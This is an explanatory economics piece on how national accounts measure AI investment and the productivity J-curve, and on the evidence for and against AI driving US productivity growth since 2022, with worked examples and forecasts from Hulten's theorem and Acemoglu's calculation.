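When a firm pays staff to retrain or reorganise their work, the benefits last for years. The US national accounts count software and research as investment, but they treat most training and reorganisation as running costs. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. The accounts do count spending on AI data centres as investment, but much of it buys imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP at the time of purchase.

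### The productivity J-curve

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the production process. The redesign costs $2 million in lost output and then earns a return of 15 per cent, or $0.3 million a year. Labour is the firm's only other input.

| Invented example, $ million a year | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Year 4 onwards |
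|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced (measured output) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Redesign work (uncounted output) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| True output | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Measured TFP, year 1 = 100 | 100 | 90 | 103 |
| True TFP, year 1 = 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In years 2 and 3, the firm employs as many people as before but its measured output falls by 10 per cent. If the ten workers had put up an office building instead, their work would have counted as investment and measured output would not have fallen.

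From year 4, the error reverses. The extra $0.3 million is the return on an asset, much as rent is the return on a building. But the accounts omit the asset, so they understate the firm's inputs and attribute the extra output to higher TFP. Output per worker is 3 per cent higher than in year 1, but its measured growth between years 3 and 4 is 14 per cent because the measured level in year 3 was too low.

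Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, derive a general formula for the error, which is roughly:

> true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = hidden investment's share of output × (growth of hidden investment − growth of the hidden capital stock)

If hidden investment is 5 per cent of output and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the stock of capital it builds grows by 10 per cent, the statistics understate TFP growth by 0.5 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 2 per cent while the stock grows by 6 per cent, the statistics overstate TFP growth by 0.2 points. The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms still spend 5 per cent of output on training and reorganisation.

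### Estimates for computers and software

Share prices reflect assets that are missing from a firm's books. If a firm's market value is $3 higher for every dollar of software it owns, investors seem to think each dollar of software comes with another $2 of these assets, such as trained staff.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses this approach and estimates that US TFP was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, because of hidden investment that accompanied computers and software. If the whole gap opened after 1990, TFP grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the official figures showed. Hidden investment linked to research made almost no difference, because research spending had grown steadily for decades.

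The correction does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version, it raised growth in 1995–2004 by more than it raised growth afterwards, which made the slowdown larger.

The estimates for computers and software are too uncertain to justify a figure as precise as 15.9 per cent. The three economists had no suitable firm-level data on either, so they relied on a 2002 study in which each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value. Allowing for the study's margin of error, that figure could be anywhere from about $4 to $20. Share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' optimism, not only investment in training.

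Ahmed Bounfour and colleagues (2026) extended the method to five countries in the International Productivity Monitor, using data on listed firms from 2006 to 2020. They find that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, and that software alone accounted for up to 1.4 points. The effects in France, Germany and Japan were small. In Britain, hidden spending on reorganisation lowered measured growth by up to 0.8 points, and the error reversed after 2018, as the J-curve predicts.

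The 1.6-point figure is the peak, reached in 2019. The software figures are also partly guesswork, because Bounfour and colleagues mostly assumed that each firm had its industry's usual ratio of software to total assets. Where investors in one country seemed to value an asset at less than its cost, the researchers used the average for all five countries. They report that their conclusions don't change if they assume no hidden investment in these cases.

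If they are right, the J-curve does not explain Europe's slow productivity growth, and Europe's gap with the United States is wider than official figures show. Their data end before generative AI, so the 1.6 points may not apply to the present boom.

### The electric motor

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half by 1920.

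A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Machines had to stand near a shaft, and the whole system ran even when only a few were in use. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then spread the factory over a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

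Owners needed new buildings, and engineers had to learn how to lay them out. Annual TFP growth in US manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David links roughly half of the increase to electric motors.

This is better evidence that new technologies take time than that statisticians mismeasure them. Even perfect statistics would have shown slow productivity growth before 1900, because few factories had motors. The accounts would also have counted the new buildings as investment, so only the time spent on planning and learning would have gone unmeasured.

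### What would count against the theory

In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that unmeasured investment can depress measured productivity for well over a decade. He argues that even persistently slow growth while AI is being widely adopted would not show that AI is having no effect. Critics can fairly reply that a theory has no explanatory value if it can account for any disappointing figure.

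But the formula limits how much missing growth hidden investment can explain. For it to account for one percentage point a year, firms would have to devote 10 per cent of output to hidden investment if that investment grew 10 points faster than the hidden stock, or 5 per cent if it grew 20 points faster. If the 5 per cent were all staff time, and labour receives 60 per cent of income, it would take up a twelfth of all paid work, or more than three hours of a 40-hour week. Surveys of employers could detect that much work. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite surveys in which firms' use of AI is still shallow even where adoption is broad, which makes so much hidden investment unlikely at present.

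The understatement also cannot last indefinitely. If hidden investment grows at a steady rate, the stock it builds eventually grows at the same rate and the error vanishes. If firms' spending on retraining and reorganisation for AI levelled off and measured TFP growth did not rise over the next several years, the J-curve would have failed as an explanation for AI. This would be true even if firms had wasted the money, because wasted money builds no asset and so creates no hidden output.

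Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a faster test. They write that a technology does not qualify as general-purpose at a given time if investment in it creates no significant intangible assets. Economists could check whether firms that invest heavily in AI are worth more than their recorded assets, though a bubble in AI shares would make the theory pass the test when it should fail.

### How a dollar of AI spending enters GDP

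Counting GDP by who buys the output gives:

> GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) describes imports as a subtraction in the GDP calculation. This removes foreign products that the other categories have already counted, so buying from abroad does not by itself make GDP smaller.

| One dollar spent on | Consumption | Investment | Imports subtracted | Effect on GDP |
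|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imported chip for a data centre | 0 | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | 0 |
| A US-built data centre with 10 cents of imported materials | 0 | +$1.00 | −$0.10 | +$0.90 |
| Cloud computing rented by a bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, unless the bank's output rises |
| Cloud computing rented by a household | +$1.00 | 0 | 0 | +$1.00 |

The chip adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but it adds to the US capital stock, so it can raise output later. Some imported chips contain American work. If a US designer pays a foreign factory 30 cents for a chip and sells it to a US data centre for $1, GDP rises by 70 cents.

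Cloud computing that a bank rents is an intermediate purchase. If the bank spends $1 on it, the cloud company's output and the bank's costs both rise by $1. If the bank's sales do not change, its contribution to GDP falls by $1, so total GDP does not change. A data centre could therefore be fully rented out and have high measured productivity while the economy gained nothing from it. If the bank uses the computing to provide $1.50 of extra services, GDP rises by $1.50.

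Renting also changes who appears to be investing. A bank that buys a server makes an investment, but if it rents one, the investment belongs to the cloud company and the bank reports only a running cost. If an AI company rents computing to train a model that it will use or sell for years, the model should in principle still count as the AI company's investment in software.

### The size of the boom

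Most of the spending comes from a few "hyperscalers", companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run the largest cloud data centres. Fortune (2025) quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that their spending on data centres and related items had quadrupled in recent years to nearly $400 billion a year. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment firm Apollo expected their total capital spending to reach about $646 billion in 2026. That is equivalent to about 2 per cent of US GDP.

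These totals are only a rough guide to AI investment in the United States, because they include foreign projects and other kinds of assets. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since it also owns warehouses. The totals can also miss data centres that the companies lease. Higher prices account for some of the increase. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom has made memory chips and other components more expensive.

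Subtracting imports reduces the boom's estimated share of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 56 to 35 per cent. GDP grew at an annualised rate of 2.1 per cent that quarter. Soto and his co-authors estimate that investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed 0.73 percentage points, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without that subtraction, the contribution would have been 1.18 points.

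Most of the striking figures for AI investment's share of GDP growth do not subtract imports. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) attributes nearly 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, James Knightley of the bank ING attributes 50 per cent of growth to all information technology and data centres, or 44 per cent to computers and software alone. GDP grew by 2.7 per cent over that year, so these shares equal about 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

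Even 0.73 points is probably too high for AI alone, because it includes all software and ordinary office computers, and firms would have increased their spending on both even without AI. However, it excludes the communications equipment in data centres, and including it would raise the figure. The import correction is approximate because the accounts do not separate business from household purchases of imported computers. The research firm Pantheon attributed only 0.3 points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors.

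None of these figures shows how fast the economy would have grown without the boom. Fortune's *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that GDP excluding information technology grew at an annualised rate of only about 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. But Furman added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would probably have grown more.

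Total investment figures support his caution. According to the Minneapolis Fed, private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 despite the surge in computing equipment, so other kinds of investment must have fallen relative to GDP. Data centres may have displaced them, but tariffs or weak demand could also explain the fall.

### Building AI capacity and using it

Data-centre investment adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. Suppose the American-made part of that investment rises from $300 billion to $400 billion in a $30 trillion economy. This adds 0.33 percentage points to GDP growth that year. If the investment stays at $400 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. A return to $300 billion would subtract 0.33 points.

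If AI lets an economy produce 1 per cent more with the same hours of work, output stays 1 per cent higher for as long as people keep using it, even if construction spending stops rising. Some investment still has to continue, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

Capacity can also grow much faster than its economic benefits. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. They propose a separate "AI GDP", which would measure how much AI the country produces but not how much the rest of the economy gains from it.

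Soto and colleagues suggest several signs that would indicate growth is starting to come from using AI, rather than from building the infrastructure for it. One is productivity rising faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in those least exposed, though such a gap could have other causes. Another is a link between capital spending and later productivity gains. In July 2026, they judged that the evidence still pointed to a building phase.

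The national accounts count data centres as investment, so the building boom does not create a J-curve by itself. Any unmeasured investment is made mainly by the customers who reorganise their work around AI. The old ratio of $12 of market value to each dollar of computers cannot apply to data-centre spending, because it would imply $11 of unmeasured assets for every recorded dollar. On Apollo's figure, that would be about $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of US GDP.

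### The 2025 System of National Accounts

In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, replacing the 2008 edition. Its most important change for AI is to count data as an asset. When a firm gathers information on its customers, the 2008 rules count only the cost of the database that holds it as investment. The new rules also count the cost of producing the data, if the firm will use them for more than a year.

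Counting more spending on data as investment will raise the level of GDP, but probably not its growth rate by much. Statistics Canada estimated that Canadians invested C$29 billion to C$40 billion in data, databases and data science in 2018, or 1.3 to 1.8 per cent of GDP, and the national accounts already included part of that. If the newly counted part is 1 per cent of GDP and grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of GDP, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

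Under the new standard, countries are also asked to show AI separately within software investment. The standard gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear and obsolescence of capital. An economy that spends heavily just to replace ageing chips looks weaker by that measure than by GDP. Staff training and reorganisation still don't count as investment, so the new accounts will still produce a J-curve. Cloud computing that firms rent for everyday use still counts as an intermediate purchase.

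Countries aim to adopt the standard in 2029 or 2030. Statistical offices normally recalculate earlier years when they make such a change, so official figures for the current boom under the new standard should appear around then.

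## Whether AI explains faster US productivity growth since 2022

Data-centre construction can lift GDP growth only temporarily, so any lasting productivity gain from AI has to come from firms using it in their work. US output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, about 0.7 percentage points faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle. AI probably did not start this pick-up. It may now be adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but most tests are too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

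### The case for and the case against

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. Fortune (2026) reports that he based this on the latest jobs figures, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 by about 400,000, and on continued growth in GDP. He estimated that productivity grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average annual growth over the previous decade, and suggested that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

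His estimate turned out to be too high. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2 per cent, down from 3.0 per cent in 2024. The revision to jobs was only about a quarter of one per cent of US employment, so it raised estimated productivity growth by only about a quarter of a point. Rising output with little hiring is also consistent with almost any explanation of higher productivity.

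Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view. Adapting Robert Solow's remark about computers, he wrote that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity, inflation or the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok goes too far on productivity, which has clearly grown faster than in the 2010s. But a national total cannot show why it grew faster, so judging AI's role requires more detailed evidence.

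### Timing

Productivity growth picked up around the middle of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Syverson notes that investment in AI was still very small relative to the economy when the pick-up began, so something else probably started it. He adds that as the pandemic eased, Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates, both of which can raise productivity. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that most of the pick-up predates generative AI, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

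AI use spread quickly after that, at least among individuals. By late 2024, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used AI tools (Fruits and Stout 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*). Firms adopted AI more slowly. In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025.

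Productivity grew by 3.0 per cent in 2024, 2.2 per cent in 2025 and 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth should have kept rising if AI had been adding more each year to an otherwise steady rate. However, the original causes of the pick-up may have faded as AI's effect grew, and annual productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more for no lasting reason. The timing is good evidence that AI did not begin the pick-up, but it does not rule out that AI added half a percentage point or more to growth over the past year.

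### The odds of a high-growth period

Economists at the San Francisco Fed have tried to estimate whether the faster growth is likely to last. They use a regime-switching model, which assumes that productivity growth alternates between long periods of high and low average growth, and varies randomly from quarter to quarter within each. An earlier version, in Matthes and Seitelman's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (2020), put the United States in the low-growth regime from 2004.

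A simplified version shows why such a model takes so long to reach a verdict. Suppose annualised growth averages 1.5 per cent in the low regime and 3 per cent in the high one, and that single quarters typically differ from the average by 3 percentage points. If both regimes are equally likely at the start, and the economy does not switch between them during the period, then:

> log odds of the high regime = number of quarters × (gap between the two averages ÷ variance) × (observed average − midpoint of the two averages)

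After 12 quarters of growth averaging 2.4 per cent, this gives log odds of 12 × (1.5 ÷ 9) × (2.4 − 2.25) = 0.3, or a probability of 57 per cent.

| Observed average growth | Probability of high regime after 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4% | 57% | 65% |
| 3.0% | 82% | 95% |

Even after three years of growth at the full high rate, the chance that the economy was still in the low-growth regime would be nearly one in five.

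In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use a model to estimate the probability that the US is in a high-growth regime. With data to the end of 2025, the probability was about 57 per cent based on labour productivity and 21 per cent based on utilisation-adjusted TFP.

The model now places the boom of the late 1990s firmly in the high regime, but its estimate for 1995 also uses data from the decades since. Abdelrahman and Foerster therefore reran it with data only up to 1997. Both probabilities were rising by then, with labour productivity giving the more optimistic signal, as it does today, but neither showed clearly that a boom had begun. Economists at the time faced even more uncertainty because they had only preliminary figures, whereas the rerun uses revised ones.

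The model would therefore produce mixed signals early in a real boom. It would also produce them during a temporary run of good quarters, so the resemblance to 1997 is only weak grounds for optimism. A similar model at the Cleveland Fed (2025) detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. In early 2025, more than two years after growth picked up, it estimated the probability of a high-growth regime at only 41 per cent, which is some evidence against a change as large as the one in the 1990s.

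Both models could take much longer to detect a smaller change. In the simplified version, growth of 2.25 per cent is halfway between the two regimes, so the probability of being in the high-growth regime would stay at 50 per cent however many years of data were added. If AI permanently raised growth from 1.5 to about 2.2 per cent, a model built to distinguish 1.5 from 3 might never clearly favour either rate. The models also estimate only how fast productivity is growing and don't identify the cause.

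### Capital, hours and TFP

Abdelrahman and Foerster interpret the gap between strong labour productivity and weak TFP as a sign of capital deepening. They think AI-related investment may have given workers better tools, but that the economy has not yet become more efficient at using labour and capital together.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, finds that capital has grown more slowly since the pandemic than in 2013–19. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that this is hard to reconcile with a boom driven by investment in new technology.

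The two findings are compatible because capital deepening depends on capital per hour worked, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private nonfarm business show that growth in hours has slowed far more than growth in capital.

| Growth, per cent a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Capital | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
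| Capital per hour | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Capital grew by 3.0 per cent in 2019 and by 2.7 per cent a year in 2023–25. Luck estimates that growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points from its 2013–19 pace. If growth in hours slowed by 1.3 points and growth in capital by 0.3, annual growth in capital per hour would be 1 point higher. With capital's usual weight of 0.4, this would add 0.4 points to productivity growth without faster investment growth.

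Capital deepening has therefore contributed, as the San Francisco Fed economists say, but mainly because hours grew slowly rather than because of a surge in new equipment. Luck's comparison also depends on its starting point. Capital has grown slightly faster since 2019 than it did in 2007–19, a period that includes the collapse in investment after the financial crisis.

The capital figures for 2024, the latest year with a detailed breakdown, show little sign of spending on AI hardware. Computers, communications equipment and similar machines contributed 0.3 percentage points to growth in capital that year, down from 0.5 points in 2022. The spending may be starting to show in the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, where business capital grew at an average rate of about 3.0 per cent over the year to mid-2026, 0.3 points faster than in recent years. If AI accounted for that entire increase,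 it would add only about 0.1 points to growth in output per hour.

Gains from using AI beyond the cost of the equipment should show up in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25, but its growth nearly halved in 2025, as AI use was spreading. Utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, the latest available. In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed likewise attributes growth since 2023 to investment and more intensive use of existing resources.

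This is the best evidence against a large AI effect in the national figures, but it has a wide margin of error. Luck cites the same adjusted series one quarter earlier, when it showed growth of 0.07 per cent over four quarters. Moving the window by one quarter changed the result by half a percentage point, so an AI contribution of that size could easily go undetected. Unmeasured investment in training and reorganisation could hide a little more.

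Luck also compares the present with the internet boom. Output grew by about 5 per cent a year in 1995–2000, well above its usual 3 per cent. This time output growth has barely changed, but firms have added fewer hours. He thinks this looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because employment lagged behind output.

The comparison with the 1990s is less informative than it seems, because the supply of workers now grows more slowly. Labour input grew by 2.2 per cent a year in the 1990s and by 1.0 per cent in 2019–25, and lower immigration has since slowed workforce growth further. Even a real technology boom would therefore bring slower output growth today than it did in the 1990s. Fleming also treats lower immigration as a possible explanation for the productivity figures themselves.

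### Industries that use more AI

If AI explains the pick-up, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed tested this with quarterly industry data in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026). Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

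Much of this link probably predates AI, since software and internet companies were improving faster than restaurants and builders long before chatbots existed. A better test is whether industries that use AI heavily have sped up. Çakır Melek and Miller also looked at how each industry's contribution to national productivity growth has changed since the 2010s, and AI use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI. That result is surprising, given how little factory productivity has grown since 2019, and suggests that the ranking of industries depends heavily on the period and the data.

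A weak correlation does not have to mean a small effect. The line that Çakır Melek and Miller fitted to their data is:

> change in an industry's contribution = 0.075 + 0.0043 × percentage of firms using AI

At an average AI use of 9 per cent, the second term is about 0.04 out of a total of 0.11. If the relationship were causal, AI would account for about a third of the pick-up, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year in their data. But there are so few industries, and the line fits them so loosely, that the true share could be anything from none to all of it.

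Their figures also show that the gains are concentrated in a few industries. The industries that contributed least, which together produce about 64 per cent of output, added nothing on balance. Retailing, information, professional services and real estate contributed the most. New technologies often start in a few industries, so this pattern is compatible with an effect from AI, but the same four industries also led in the 2010s, before AI arrived in its present form, and retailing uses little of it.

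Retailing also complicates Syverson's version of the test. For each sector, he compares the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, counting larger firms more heavily. Information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it the least. Sectors with higher AI use improved more on average, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

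Leaving out retailing more than doubles the correlation and makes chance a much less likely explanation. Syverson admits this is "thin statistical ice". Dropping the sector that fits worst will improve almost any correlation, and there is no good reason to treat retailing as an exception. Retailing was also central to the computer-driven revival of the 1990s, as the Economist notes in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, republished by The Nightly. A similar revival may be happening in shops now without much generative AI.

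Recent industry figures do not show faster TFP growth among heavy users of AI either. TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024, with the largest gains in retailing and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). In 2025 it rose in only 7 of 19, with the largest gain in wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's report on the latest release.

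International data are more favourable to the AI explanation. Alexander Bick and co-authors (2026) compared industries in 31 countries and found that productivity had grown faster where AI use was higher, though they do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. The relationship was about as strong in Europe as in the United States, yet Europe has had no comparable recovery in productivity growth. That makes AI a less likely explanation for the stronger US recovery, since it could account for the difference only to the extent that Americans use it more.

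The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the clearest candidate for a visible effect of AI on productivity. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, against 2.2 per cent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector's output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7 per cent a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about 6 percentage points above average.

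The sector has only 1.8 per cent of US jobs but produces roughly a twentieth of GDP, so six extra percentage points of growth there would add a substantial 0.3 points or so to national productivity growth. But the sector sells AI and computing as well as using them, and computing rented to other firms raises GDP only if those firms produce more. One year of fast growth is not enough to show how much came from programmers working faster and how much from data centres gaining customers.

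### Labour hoarding

Luck's alternative explanation is labour hoarding, in which firms keep more workers than they currently need so that they don't have to find new ones later. Suppose a firm needs 97 workers to meet its orders but keeps 100. It can later raise output by about 3 per cent without hiring anyone. If that increase is spread over three years, it adds about one percentage point a year to the firm's productivity growth, and then the effect stops.

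Luck argues that many firms kept surplus staff in 2020 and 2021, a practice known as labor hoarding, and have since put them to fuller use as output grew. From 2022, growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. Luck also tested six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where growth in hours had slowed, or where productivity had accelerated by 2024. When he analyzed hoarding and AI exposure together, only hoarding had a clear relationship with hours.

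This is good evidence that hoarding affected hiring, but it does not establish that hoarding caused the rise in productivity. The successful prediction is about hours worked, and part of its success could be due to measurement error. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, that industry would seem to have hoarded workers then and shed them afterwards.

Hoarding also fits poorly with average productivity growth since 2019. Building up surplus staff lowers productivity and reducing the surplus raises it by about the same amount, so the effects should roughly cancel out over a whole cycle. Yet output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, well above the earlier 1.5 per cent. According to Çakır Melek and Miller, productivity was already above its pre-pandemic trend in late 2022 and has since risen further above it. If surplus staff had been the main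 cause, productivity should have started below the trend and climbed back. Hoarding could explain the higher average only if firms now keep fewer spare workers than they did in 2019.

Luck concludes that his result rules out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, though he accepts that it does not rule out gains within individual firms. Smaller industry-wide effects could easily go unnoticed. If AI added 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth, all of it in industries that make up a third of the economy, productivity in those industries would grow 0.6 points a year faster. Growth rates commonly differ between industries by several points, so a test with a few dozen industries would probably miss an effect of that size. The data also end before most of the growth in business use of AI.

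Whether AI explains the faster growth matters for public finances. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the US government's official budget projections, added a productivity gain from AI to its forecast in February 2026. It estimates that each 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth changes federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher than projected if the part of the pick-up that came from slower growth in hours worked reversed.

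### What firms report

Surveys of executives avoid having to separate AI's effect from other influences on an industry, but they depend on managers' judgement. In the largest such survey, central banks and universities asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for only about 1.5 hours a week, and roughly nine in ten reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years.

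If the remaining tenth had gained 5 per cent on average, productivity across all the firms would have risen by 0.5 per cent in three years, or less than 0.2 points a year. The true figure could be higher, because few managers could detect a gain of 1 per cent among everything else that affects their sales and costs. If every firm that reported no effect had gained 1 per cent, that would add another 0.3 points a year. The managers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or almost 0.5 points a year.

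American executives are more positive in a survey run with the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use is already widespread but shallow, and that the gains are largest in finance and highly skilled services. Executives attributed the gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs.

Managers perceived larger gains than the economists could find in figures such as revenue. The economists' explanation, according to Fortune (2026), is that the extra output takes time to arrive. This is plausible for new products, which firms have to develop and sell before earning revenue from them. It is equally possible that managers overestimate the benefits of a tool they have just paid for. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies also mention AI more often when they discuss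 productivity with investors. But companies have an incentive to do so while investors are paying high prices for AI-related investments.

The largest estimate based on firms' accounts comes from Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), who studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raises output per worker by about 4 per cent, with no loss of jobs. Better firms tend to adopt new technology first, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would exaggerate the gain. To reduce this problem, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI. This method works only if the kinds of firm that adopted AI early in America had no other reason to do well in Europe. That is doubtful for firms already investing heavily in software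 and data.

Taken at face value, a gain of 4 per cent could explain nearly half of the pick-up. If the firms that have started using AI since 2022 produce 30 per cent of US output, and each gained 4 per cent, output per hour would be 1.2 per cent higher. Over four years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year. However, the gain raises the level of productivity only once, so it would add to growth only while more firms were adopting AI or existing users were finding better ways to use it.

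### AI revenue compared with GDP

Customers' spending on AI gives a rough check on these figures. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output but are still small relative to the economy. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. This is about 0.16 per cent of US GDP, and some of it comes from households and foreign customers.

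Suppose American firms spend $100 billion a year on AI services, and each dollar raises their output by $3. Subtracting that spending leaves a net gain of $200 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of GDP. If the gain built up over three years, it would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

To explain the whole pick-up, AI would need to have raised output per hour by about 2.8 per cent over four years, a gain worth roughly $900 billion a year. On the same assumed spending, each dollar spent on AI would have to produce a net gain of $9. Some uses of AI may well be that profitable, and many workers use free versions that generate no revenue. But an average return that high would be hard to reconcile with most executives' reports that AI has had no effect on productivity.

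## Forecasts built up from time saved on tasks

Economists cannot yet isolate AI's effect on growth in national statistics, so many forecasters start from individual tasks. They estimate how much time AI saves on a task, how much of the economy's work consists of such tasks and how many firms will use AI for them, then multiply these estimates. The main forecasts of this kind for the United States range from about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

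### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When firms find a cheaper way of doing some of the economy's work:

> rise in TFP ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × proportional cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of all costs and new software makes it 30 per cent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.6 per cent fewer inputs. If the spare bookkeepers find equally productive work elsewhere, TFP rises by about 0.6 per cent. Even if bookkeeping became free, TFP would rise by only about 2 per cent.

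The theorem assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for small changes, because a large saving changes the task's share of costs. If bookkeeping becomes very cheap and firms want little more of it, it shrinks to a tiny share of their costs, and further savings on it hardly matter.

Once firms have added capital in response to a gain in total factor productivity, the rise in output per hour is that gain divided by labour's share of income, which is about 0.6.

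### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. He multiplies four estimates: the share of tasks, weighted by economic importance, that AI could speed up (19.9 per cent); the share of those that firms will find worth automating within ten years (23 per cent); the reduction in labour cost for each automated task (27 per cent); and labour's share of the task's total cost (57 per cent).

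> 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

TFP is therefore about 0.7 per cent higher after ten years. Once firms have added capital, output per hour is about 1.2 per cent higher, which adds 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. Acemoglu thinks these estimates may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year TFP gain to a little over 0.5 per cent.

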